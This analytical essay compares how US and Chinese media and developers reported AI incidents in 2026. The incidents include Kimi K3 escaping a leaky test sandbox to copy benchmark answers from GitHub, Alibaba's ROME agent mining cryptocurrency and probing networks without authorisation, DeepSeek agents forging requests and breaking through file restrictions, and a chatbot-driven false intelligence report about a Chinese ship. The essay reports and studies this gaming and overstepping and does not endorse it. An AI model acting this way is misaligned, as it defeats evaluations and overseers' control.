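Frontier gave K3 a set of security puzzles and ran them with Inspect, free testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The sandbox blocked most of the web but left open a few sites that supply software packages, including GitHub, where programmers share code. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) reports that K3 checked which sites it could reach, downloaded the test's official files from GitHub and read the solution in them.

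Frontier and AISI disagreed about who was at fault. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, conceded the sandbox had a leak. But he said K3's use of it suggested the model lacked its rivals' internal guardrails. AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users have to configure Inspect themselves. Frontier replied that it had used the default settings.

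Singer's claim about guardrails needs more evidence than this. Frontier would have to put American models in the same leaky sandbox and see whether they left GitHub alone, and the press reports mention no such comparison. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), a comment from the British think tank Chatham House, says AISI had published research in July showing that every model it tested would sometimes cheat. Frontier's test is good evidence that K3 cheats when it can, but not that it cheats more than other models.

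### Western reports on K3

The first English-language headlines made the event sound like an escape. Asharq Al-Awsat ran Reuters' report as *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). The Straits Times ran Bloomberg's as *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), which quoted Singer calling K3 "a very good hacking model". Some accounts also overstated the British government's role. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) places the tests in the UK, but an American company ran them using British software.

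Copying answers from a public website is weak evidence of how well a model can hack. The American and British governments had already measured K3's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no defenders.

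The same assessment gives Singer some support. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but the public versions have them on. So although K3 was worse at hacking than the best American models, anybody could download it, and it did not refuse to attempt attacks. The Next Web (2026) reported Frontier's version of this argument, which was that the American models that had carried out attacks were unreleased or had lowered safeguards, while K3 had attacked nobody but was already available to the public.

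Most of these reports also placed the K3 incident in a series that began with American companies' models. Bloomberg named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as earlier cases and noted that their models, unlike K3, had hacked outside organisations. The word "also" in Moon's (2026) headline, *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, refers to such earlier cases. Paganini wrote that the incident was no "isolated embarrassment for one Chinese lab" and focused on the faulty network settings and how such leaks affect test scores. Ticong also drew a lesson about testing. Several headlines gave the model's nationality, but few of the articles used the incident to argue that Chinese AI as a whole is dangerous.

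Bloomberg, Ticong and Paganini also did not connect the incident with the accusation that Moonshot had copied an American model. HRIC noted that the White House's science and technology director had said in July that Moonshot "distilled" Anthropic's model Fable to build K3, on a scale that might justify sanctions. Distilling means training one model on another's outputs. The accusation was part of a separate argument about who was winning the AI race, and Chatham House complained on 24 July that this argument was crowding out the question of what the models could do. The evidence of K3's behaviour came two weeks later from a start-up that sells security, and technology reporters covered it.

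Americans also used K3 as an argument in a dispute about guardrails, much as David Sacks had used GLM-5.2. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), an August essay on Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, cites K3 as a reason why restricting American models will fail to control AI. The essay argues that because K3 is free and open, "it's not possible for it to have guardrails". That is too strong, since a developer can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but it is mostly right in practice, because users can train the refusals away.

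### Chinese reports on K3

Chinese readers could learn of the incident within two days. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026) ("Kimi K3 has lost control too… straight-A AI escapes the sandbox just to find the answers") is by QbitAI (量子位), a commercial technology account like AI Era. It appeared on the portal ifeng and, under the byline of 衡宇 (2026) (Heng Yu), on Sina. The article treats K3 as a clever pupil who peeked at the answers and, "luckily", attacked nobody. It also lists the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases at length and blames badly configured tests for most of them. But it does quote a Frontier researcher's criticism that K3 had nothing to stop it from cheating or leaving the sandbox. It ends with an internet user's suspicion that AI companies now use escapes to show off their models.

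Three days later, the business newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) published the fullest account in either language, *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) ("Kimi K3 'breaks out' and runs to GitHub to 'copy the answers'! Loss of control, or a hole in the test?"). Its reporter asked Moonshot for an interview, but the company declined to comment. The reporter also found a warning that Bloomberg, Ticong and Paganini do not mention. In a technical report of 27 July, Moonshot's team had written that stronger agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may try "reward hacking", which means collecting the reward for a task without doing it as intended. In early experiments, the team had also seen agents accidentally crash the operating system several times.

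National Business Daily did push a line of its own, that Chinese models are clearly worse at cyberattacks than American ones. This was an odd line for a Chinese newspaper, but in this case being behind was reassuring. The newspaper accurately reported figures from the American and British assessment, including the one complete attack on the simulated network, but left out the finding that K3's safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting attacks. An expert it interviewed, Wang Tiezhen, formerly of Hugging Face, said K3 had only fetched information through a connection that was already open. He also wanted independent auditors to examine models before they become better at attacking.

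The Japanese edition of People's Daily Online compared OpenAI's agents to *The Terminator* in July, while QbitAI later used a schoolroom analogy for K3. Some of that difference is fair, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers and K3 read files that anyone can read. Some of it may come from comparing a state outlet with a commercial one. It is unclear whether or how Xinhua, CCTV or the Chinese edition of People's Daily covered K3, so the most useful comparison is missing.

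### What Alibaba and DeepSeek researchers disclosed

K3's cheating became news because an outside company found it and wanted people to know. The developers disclosed the other two cases themselves, in a way that was unlikely to attract attention.

*Let It Flow* (2025), an English-language paper from a team linked to Alibaba, introduces an agent called ROME. Security alerts during training led the team to discover that the agent had been probing internal networks and mining cryptocurrency without authorisation. This is arguably worse than what K3 did, because K3 took a shortcut to the answer it had been asked for, while mining cryptocurrency had nothing to do with ROME's work. The team describes the episode in a subsection of a chapter on training data, after pages on how to collect computer code.

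*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system of sandboxes in which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. The paper was published in English in September and has more than a hundred authors, the last of whom is DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Its list of conditions that the system has to cope with includes the sentence "Agent execution is untrustworthy."

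The evidence for that sentence comes later in the paper. Agents searched log files for leftover answers, tried to forge user requests, and looked online for existing solutions to their tasks. After DeepSeek restricted access to some files, one agent tried to get around the restriction and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down. Other failures involved no cheating. One agent ran an ordinary search command across the whole machine and triggered a bug that crashed it. Huang and colleagues write that no single mechanism can prevent all of this, and that the access controls they describe solve only part of the problem.

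Thorbecke's October column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), says that the DeepSeek paper "bluntly warns" about agents. The quotation is accurate, but the tone of the original is different. Engineers routinely call a program untrusted when they have to run it without knowing what it will do, and DeepSeek was explaining why it needed strong walls between sandboxes, not joining the debate about whether AI might escape human control. Still, an agent that attacks a restriction placed on it is doing something many people in that debate worry about. If an American laboratory had reported the same behaviour in a press release, it would probably have made headlines.

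DeepSeek and the ROME team disclosed their incidents even though, unlike OpenAI, they had no outside victim to force them to, so Chinese developers are not simply hiding such incidents. But the DeepSeek paper omits the dates and frequency of its incidents. Both papers are also in English, so most Chinese readers would hear of them only if an account like QbitAI wrote about them.

### OpenClaw and warnings at home

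Chinese officials do sometimes tell the public that agents are risky. Early in 2026, OpenClaw, a foreign-made agent, set off a frenzy in China that Thorbecke calls "short-lived". Even people with no technical background tried it, and the authorities and state media warned the public about it.

The episode shows that agent risk is not a forbidden subject in China. It is weaker evidence of how officials would treat a Chinese agent, because OpenClaw's maker was foreign and officials could warn users without criticising a Chinese company or regulator. The robotaxi coverage suggests that in a harder case, ministries might act firmly while Xinhua refers to "recent safety events".

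### Why the Chinese record is smaller

No Chinese developer appears to have published a report like OpenAI's from August, which included a timeline and involved outside investigators. Several explanations are plausible, and they apply to different kinds of failure.

Weaker models explain some of the difference. A model that could not run its own code on any of 41 targets is unlikely to break into a company as OpenAI's agents did. But ROME and DeepSeek's agents did not need advanced hacking skills to mine cryptocurrency or crash a server. Weaker capabilities should make Chinese incidents milder, but not necessarily rarer.

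A lack of outside testing does not explain K3 well, because anyone with enough computing power can run it. Frontier reported the cheating ten days after Moonshot released the weights. But ROME misbehaved while its developer was training it, and testing a finished model cannot reveal what happened during training. In such cases, everyone depends on what the developer chooses to publish, in both China and America.

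Censors do remove news of accidents. According to HRIC's July report, mentions of a light aircraft that hit Beijing's tallest skyscraper disappeared from social media, as did critical WeChat posts about a fatal dam breach in Guangxi. Those events raised questions about officials' competence. A model that cheats on an American company's test doesn't raise such questions, and two large portals carried QbitAI's article about the cheating. Censorship would matter more if a Chinese AI agent damaged a hospital or a power grid, and the public might never know that reports had been removed.

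Western reporters also have trouble working in China. A 2025 survey by the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China, cited by HRIC, found that they face harassment and refusals of access on a growing range of topics. These obstacles make it harder to meet the kind of unhappy engineers who are sources for so many American stories, but they cannot explain why a reporter would overlook a paper in English that anyone can download. National Business Daily, a Chinese outlet, also got no more information from Moonshot than Bloomberg did.

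Vocabulary may matter more than access. According to Thorbecke's summary, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has argued that many Westerners do not realise how far along China is in building AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. Misbehaviour could be escaping notice for the same reason, since a journalist who searches for "rogue AI" will not find a paper about sandbox infrastructure. Of these explanations, the way Chinese developers disclose failures has the most direct evidence, because the ROME and DeepSeek cases were both public but easy to miss.

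### Eric Xu's remark

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered a simpler explanation. According to Reuters, which Thorbecke quotes, he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", and added that they needed to find a balance.

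Xu has a point about the most serious risks. The government tests show a wide gap in hacking ability, and people who have never watched their own model break into another company may find it hard to share the Americans' alarm. But his advice does not follow, because developers who expect danger at the next level of ability have reason to prepare before they reach it, and they can learn roughly what to expect from the American and British assessment. Huawei also sells AI chips, so it would profit if Chinese developers sped up.

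Thorbecke objects that racing is the wrong answer for both countries. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, by Bloomberg Intelligence's count, and its industry is investing heavily in agents, so she expects worrying behaviour from Chinese systems before long. DeepSeek's paper suggests that such behaviour has already started. One unit of the company's system runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. At that scale, something an agent does once in a million runs will happen about three times a day.

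## A false AI intelligence report about a Chinese ship

Researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek chose to publish their agents' misbehaviour, but armed forces have much stronger reasons to keep an AI failure secret. In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false because an analyst had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. Officials found the mistake when military aircraft were already in the air. The public learned of it on 18 September from a CNN exclusive by Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

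### What CNN could and could not establish

The evidence for the episode comes from anonymous sources. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that four people familiar with it told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. Retellings differ on who mentioned the aircraft. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the other two sources, while Brittiney V (2026), in the personal newsletter post *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification*, credits one of the two who described the boarding and a fifth person. A single source supplied the most quoted words, that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

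Four sources are a respectable number for a story about a secret operation, though they may have shared a motive, such as opposition to the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, promising to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and give leading models to three million civilian and military staff.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. It also did not specify where the ship was bound, as AFP noted in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). The ship's name, flag and owner are not public either. The flag matters because a Chinese-owned ship may be registered in another country, and a foreign navy usually needs the flag country's consent to board a ship on the high seas.

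The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer AFP's. Coverage over the next two days contains no official confirmation or denial. Unlike the case of OpenAI's agents, this one has no technical account to compare with the news stories, so everything below about how the error spread depends on CNN's sources.

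### Where someone could have caught the error

The analyst began by asking a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst could have checked that conclusion against the manifest and the intercepts right away. It would have been easiest to check then, because nobody else had seen the claim yet.

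The claim also needed checking even if the chatbot was usually right. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear parts, and a chatbot always recognises them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of other ships. Out of 10,000 ships, it would flag the one carrying nuclear parts and about 100 others, so about 99 percent of its alarms would be false. Even if analysts asked only about suspicious ships, and one in 100 of those carried nuclear parts, about half the alarms would be false. These figures are invented, but real searches for rare cargo have the same problem.

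The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. This added no evidence, but it put the claim in the format that officers associate with ordinary, vetted intelligence. Schuler thinks this made the flawed analysis look conventional. A note that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and from which documents, would have shown readers what to verify. It is unknown whether the report had such a note, but the late discovery of the error suggests that it did not, or that nobody acted on it.

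The report then circulated through the military. If the analyst worked for the Pacific command, as Brittiney V writes, the report must have travelled from Hawaii to people planning an operation in another command's region, who would have had less chance to ask the analyst how sure he or she was. A second analyst working from the original intelligence could have caught the error at this stage. But the American military and intelligence agencies use different AI systems under different safety procedures, and CNN found no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

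Officers also had reasons to believe the claim. Ward's *Did US forces raid ship headed to Iran from China* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that US special forces had earlier boarded a ship sailing from China to Iran, several hundred miles off Sri Lanka, and destroyed cargo that could have been useful for conventional weapons. In April, American forces seized an Iranian-flagged ship, and President Trump said it held "a gift from China". AFP's *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift' for Iran* (2026) reported Beijing's denial. People are least likely to ask for evidence when a claim fits what they already suspect, and a report of nuclear parts on a Chinese ship would have fitted the suspicions of many officers.

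In a final check shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Jerusalem Post credits the analyst with this discovery, but Schuler and AFP both credit officials. The newspaper probably confused the person who caused the error with those who found it. Whoever found it, the check that stopped the operation required only what was already available at the start.

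### An unreliable tool or a careless analyst

Some technology sites made the AI the subject of their headlines, where CNN had used the US military. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) at least added "report says". TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* and Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) have no such qualification, so they present one anonymous person's opinion as fact. That opinion may be right, but the raid near Sri Lanka did not start a war, and nobody outside the two governments can tell how Beijing would have responded to a boarding that found nothing.

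In the shipping press, The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* took a drier tone. It began by noting that every user knows AI, particularly older and cheaper chatbots, sometimes produces false results. This makes the error sound ordinary and shifts attention to why an armed force acted on such a result.

Defense One (2026) describes a study from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". If it affects intelligence analysts too, telling them to be careful will not be enough, and the military will need a check by somebody who has not seen the model's answer.

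Blaming AI can also be convenient. After an American missile killed more than 150 people at an Iranian school, critics suspected AI, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted former military officials and others who held humans responsible. In the ship case, anonymous sources blamed the AI. Officials have a reason to shift blame if they like the technology or want to protect colleagues. Outsiders cannot judge how misleading the chatbot's answer was without its logs, but they can say that a human circulated it and that others prepared to act on it.

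American coverage mostly treated the episode as a domestic problem of military procurement and supervision. *‘Truly alarming’: Backlash erupts after false report ‘almost started a war’* (2026), from the partisan site Raw Story, collected angry reactions from American social media. China appeared as the opponent in a possible war and as a reason to hurry, because officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind it in AI. Neither Schuler nor AFP discussed whether Washington had told Beijing about the mistake.

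### Global Times in two languages

Within hours of CNN's story, the state tabloid Global Times (环球时报) published *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026) ("CNN reveals: US military misled by AI, nearly stormed Chinese vessel"). The article mostly follows CNN's account, but in a mocking tone. It says that the analyst had used AI to "write nonsense" (胡写) and that the model had made a jumbled stew (乱炖) of public information, internal information and its own hallucinations. It also says the Chinese ship was "nearly framed" (险些栽赃), which implies intent, although CNN had described a blunder.

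The article adds one detail that CNN had not reported, quoting the false report as saying that the ship was taking nuclear parts "to Iran". That destination is a natural guess during a war with Iran, but a Chinese reader would take it as part of the leaked intelligence.

The article ends with the views of unnamed internet users who think the US military is blaming AI for its own old weaknesses. They cite the false claims about weapons of mass destruction before the invasion of Iraq and the mistaken bombing of a medicine factory in Sudan. Their argument has some force, since the analyst and the officers did not have to believe the chatbot. The article proposes no remedy and does not mention cooperation with the United States.

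A day later, the newspaper's English article focused on cooperation. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) accurately summarised CNN's report, including CNN's uncertainty about the type of chatbot. Shen Yi, who directs a cyberspace institute at Fudan University, told Feng that cooperation on AI safety was "a practical requirement for crisis management". He said it should start with ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises, and need not involve sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, wanted analysts to keep checking information against several sources, as did American critics of the Pentagon.

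Two articles are thin evidence that Global Times mocks America at home and appeals to it abroad, especially as the first was a quick rewrite of breaking news and the second had another day for interviews. The date also mattered, because Xi Jinping was due in Washington on 24 September with AI on the agenda, which gave editors good reason to present the episode as an argument for talks. Chinese specialists had been making that argument for some time. A June essay collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy included one on rivalry and cooperation between the two countries in military AI.

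Other Chinese outlets dramatized the story. Zhi News, which belongs to Shenzhen's state broadcaster, asked whether AI had nearly set off a conflict between China and America in *AI差点引爆中美冲突？* (直新闻, 2026). It relied on Global Times and promoted a hashtag about the US military's credulity. Guancha, a news site known for its nationalism, ran the headline *美媒：误判中国船只所载货物，AI险惹大祸* ("US media: AI misjudges Chinese vessel's cargo, nearly causes disaster") (尧, 2026), which blamed AI much as TechSpot's had.

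No foreign ministry comment on the ship has been found, though there may have been one. The ministry can be blunt about American military AI. In March, when a reporter asked about Pentagon plans to use AI tools to search Chinese power grids for weaknesses, spokesperson Mao Ning called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). Even the Chinese Global Times article was mild by comparison, and did not demand an apology or an explanation.

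### Why this failure is hard to report

Most of the failures described so far were seen by people outside the organisation at fault. Passengers sat in Baidu's stalled cars, and Hugging Face found intruders on its servers. The crew of the Chinese ship may have seen nothing unusual, because the boarding never happened. Only the United States knew about the failure, so any warning had to come from there.

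The Americans had good reasons to keep quiet. A full account would have revealed to Beijing that the United States had secret signals intelligence about the ship's cargo, which might have led Chinese shippers to change how they communicate. It would have exposed a weakness in American intelligence analysis during a war. Washington would also have had to admit that American forces had been ready to put armed men on a Chinese ship, and Beijing could have published that admission.

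Beijing would also have had trouble knowing whether to believe such an account. A government that had backed out of a deliberate provocation might blame a chatbot too, and China could not have checked the explanation without seeing the intelligence. A company can invite outside investigators, as OpenAI did, but no military will let a rival read its analysts' chat logs.

Keeping the error secret also had a downside. Six days before a summit, CNN's sources revealed most of what the Pentagon might have wanted to hide. Chinese officials who read the story would have had to wonder how many similar errors had never leaked.

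### What a warning could have done

The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. If it had existed in the spring, it would have been useless for most of this episode, because the officers planning the boarding saw the report as an intelligence success, and nobody involved knew there was an AI incident until the final check.

Before the forces moved, an ordinary diplomatic question might have helped more. American officials asked one in 1993, when American intelligence suspected that the Chinese ship Yin He was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. According to ADST's *Spy vs Spy* (2018), an oral history from an American association of diplomats, officials began by assuming that the Chinese government did not know about the shipment. They first asked the foreign ministry whether selling such a chemical abroad would break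 Chinese law. The ministry said it would, and the American ambassador then presented the accusation. Inspectors later searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals.

The Yin He episode involved no AI, but the intelligence was still wrong. It caused lasting resentment in China, though diplomacy led to an agreed search instead of a raid. Asking a similar question in 2026 would have taken time, giving people more chance to find the error. Diplomats preparing such a serious accusation would probably have asked what evidence supported it. If the cargo had been real, though, the question could have given the crew a chance to throw it overboard. Global Times listed Iraq and Sudan but left out the Yin He, the closest match.

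Once the aircraft were in the air, the Americans could have called the Chinese military to explain that they were after a cargo and were not attacking Chinese shipping in general. This might have prevented a violent response if Chinese warships were nearby. But Beijing would probably still have objected to the boarding, and the call would not have exposed the chatbot's mistake unless it led someone to reread the intelligence.

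The incident channel would have been most useful if the boarding had gone ahead and the Americans had discovered the error afterwards. Beijing would have had to decide within hours whether the raid was deliberate. If the Americans had promptly admitted that an AI-assisted report was wrong and offered to release the ship and pay for any damage, Chinese leaders would have had a reason to wait. They would have been more likely to believe the admission if both sides had already used the channel to admit smaller errors.

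After the halt, the United States could still have warned China, without identifying the ship, that an analyst had used AI to reach a conclusion and then to write it up, and that the finished report made the evidence look stronger than it was. The Chinese military could make the same mistake with its own chatbots, and the warning would meet Shen's condition that neither side reveal its models or data. CNN asked the Pentagon for comment before publishing, so Washington had at least a little time to tell Beijing first. Neither government appears to have said whether Washington did so.

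## Warnings about AI danger and the charge of fearmongering

Accidents lead some people to warn that much worse ones are coming. In September 2026 the most prominent warning came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Chinese state media accused him of using fear to hold China back. President Trump also dismissed such warnings and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China. Two months later the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal published a warning similar to Amodei's.

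### The "American disease"

Chinese state media had been criticising Anthropic since at least the spring. On 14 May, during Trump's visit to China, the company published a policy paper on competition with China. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026), the company argued that Washington could secure a lasting lead through 2028 if it closed the loopholes in its controls now. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that Anthropic wanted tougher measures instead of dialogue.

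On 30 August a writer for the CCTV commentary channel Yuyuan Tantian (2026) went much further, contrasting the "stunningly beautiful" future Amodei has promised, in which most diseases are curable, with a company people now associate with "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". According to ChinaTalk, the piece also portrays Anthropic as a tool of Washington's AI arms race, run by people who sincerely believe their safety standards are the world's. The writer calls this the "American disease" and thinks its most dangerous feature is the lack of self-doubt.

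The commentary also makes a more careful argument for separating real safety threats from ordinary technological competition. The writer objects that Americans call Chinese models a threat because they are cheaper and more open, and says that if an American company has the power to define the rules, "its competitors will forever be placed on the 'unsafe' side of the line". The writer asks for a scientific definition that both sides can accept.

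The claim that Anthropic is a tool of Washington is hard to reconcile with how the Trump administration has treated the company. In February the administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Fudan University's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* described the dispute without hostility and relayed Amodei's view that he was drawing an ethical line. Yuyuan Tantian also cites a warning from China's industry ministry that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' location and identity markers to remote servers without consent. The ministry may be right, but the commentary treats a Chinese authority's verdict on the safety of an American product as settled.

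### Amodei's essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because "neither company is acting responsibly". Four days later Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly.

He gave two reasons. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He wrote that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could do catastrophic damage, and that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He admitted that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic.

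Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, almost like employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress. He wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. These steps need not come strictly in order, and he expects some to be much harder than others.

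The essay also proposes ways to hold China back. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that America and the rest of the world would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He expected such measures to "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly", according to a Global Times report republished by People's Daily Online as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

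### The "Cold War playbook"

Global Times responded to the essay two days later with an editorial calling it a "Cold War playbook", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The newspaper wrote that Amodei's true agenda was to curb China's AI development, preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance. The same day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance.

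The editors were right about the curbs, but Amodei argues for them openly and at length, so "true agenda" is an odd description. The charge of exclusion is wrong, because he says slowing AI worldwide will require cooperation with China. Most of the danger he describes comes from American companies, including his own.

The editorial does not deny the danger either. It warns that shutting China out would raise the "risks of loss of control". Global Times had reported on 10 September that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade, and it did not question their motives (translated in Cowhig (2026), *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in Global Times on the day of the editorial, used American disclosures as evidence that the risks are real.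 One was Anthropic's admission that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems in four incidents during security tests.

Some difference in tone was to be expected between a news item and an editorial. But the newspaper reported the warning calmly when it came alone, and became hostile when Amodei combined it with a demand for chip controls.

### Who may define safety

A better argument against Anthropic than the editorial's is that the company has a conflict of interest. Whoever decides what counts as dangerous AI also influences which models companies may sell and which countries may buy chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants them to have fewer chips. Chinese officials therefore have good reason not to let Anthropic decide which AI is dangerous, even if Amodei is sincere and right about the danger.

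Anthropic's statements support the factual part of this. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He added that Anthropic had stopped serving companies anywhere whose majority owners are based in restricted regions such as China. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported the company's renewed call for tighter controls in July. The clearest support came in September, when Amodei assured his readers that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

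Defenders of Amodei can reply that a warning may be true whoever profits from it. Outside investigators have confirmed what OpenAI's agents did. Coxon gave up his job to accuse his employer, which was unlikely to help it sell shares. The warnings also continued after Anthropic went public in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is a small sacrifice, but a company interested only in hype would not need to make it.

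The defenders can also argue that chip controls follow from the fear of AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies are twelve months ahead and need nine extra months to make their next models safe. They can take those months and still be ahead. If the lead shrinks to three months and they still take nine, a Chinese developer, whose precautions nobody in America can check, would reach that level first. On this view, chip controls protect the time American companies need for safety work. Amodei also does not ask for Anthropic to be the judge, since the evaluators would come from outside the company.

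This reasoning is sound for the country in front, but it looks much worse from Beijing, because China would have to accept a wider gap on the promise that Americans will spend the time on safety and not on weapons. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. One likely reaction is to speed up, which would use up the time the controls were supposed to provide. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that America would still control it after winning.

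If very powerful AI arrives within three years, controls that delay China for three years might matter enormously. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* argues that if it takes more than a decade, the controls may mostly push China to build its own chip industry and become immune to later ones. The evaluators could make the American promise easier to check, especially if they published their findings in Chinese, as METR did in August. But METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, is American.

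Anthropic can provide useful evidence about what its own models do, but it isn't an acceptable judge of everyone else's. Yuyuan Tantian's request for a shared definition is therefore reasonable, although somebody would have to write it, and the Chinese industry ministry is no more neutral than Anthropic. Krasodomski (2026) reaches a similar view from the Western side in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for Chatham House. He thinks people should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not use it as cover to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

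### Dismissal in Washington

The day after the essay appeared, Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen. He said that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium because America would lose its edge over China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Johnson also said AI companies could regulate themselves. However, both men accepted a need for "guardrails".

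Qi's article, also from Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say that Amodei and his opponents in Washington share the aim of containing China. Both do want to keep the American lead, but they disagree about whether to make AI companies slow down and let inspectors in, which affects the likelihood of another break-in. A Chinese reader who learns only of the shared aim would miss the part of the American debate that matters most for China's own safety.

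People in Washington have long argued that the US is in an AI race with China, and companies have profited from this argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to at least 2019, when the defence secretary called on technology companies to help the military against China's ambitions. Palantir and Scale AI later lobbied for more military spending on AI to counter China, and both won lucrative contracts. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

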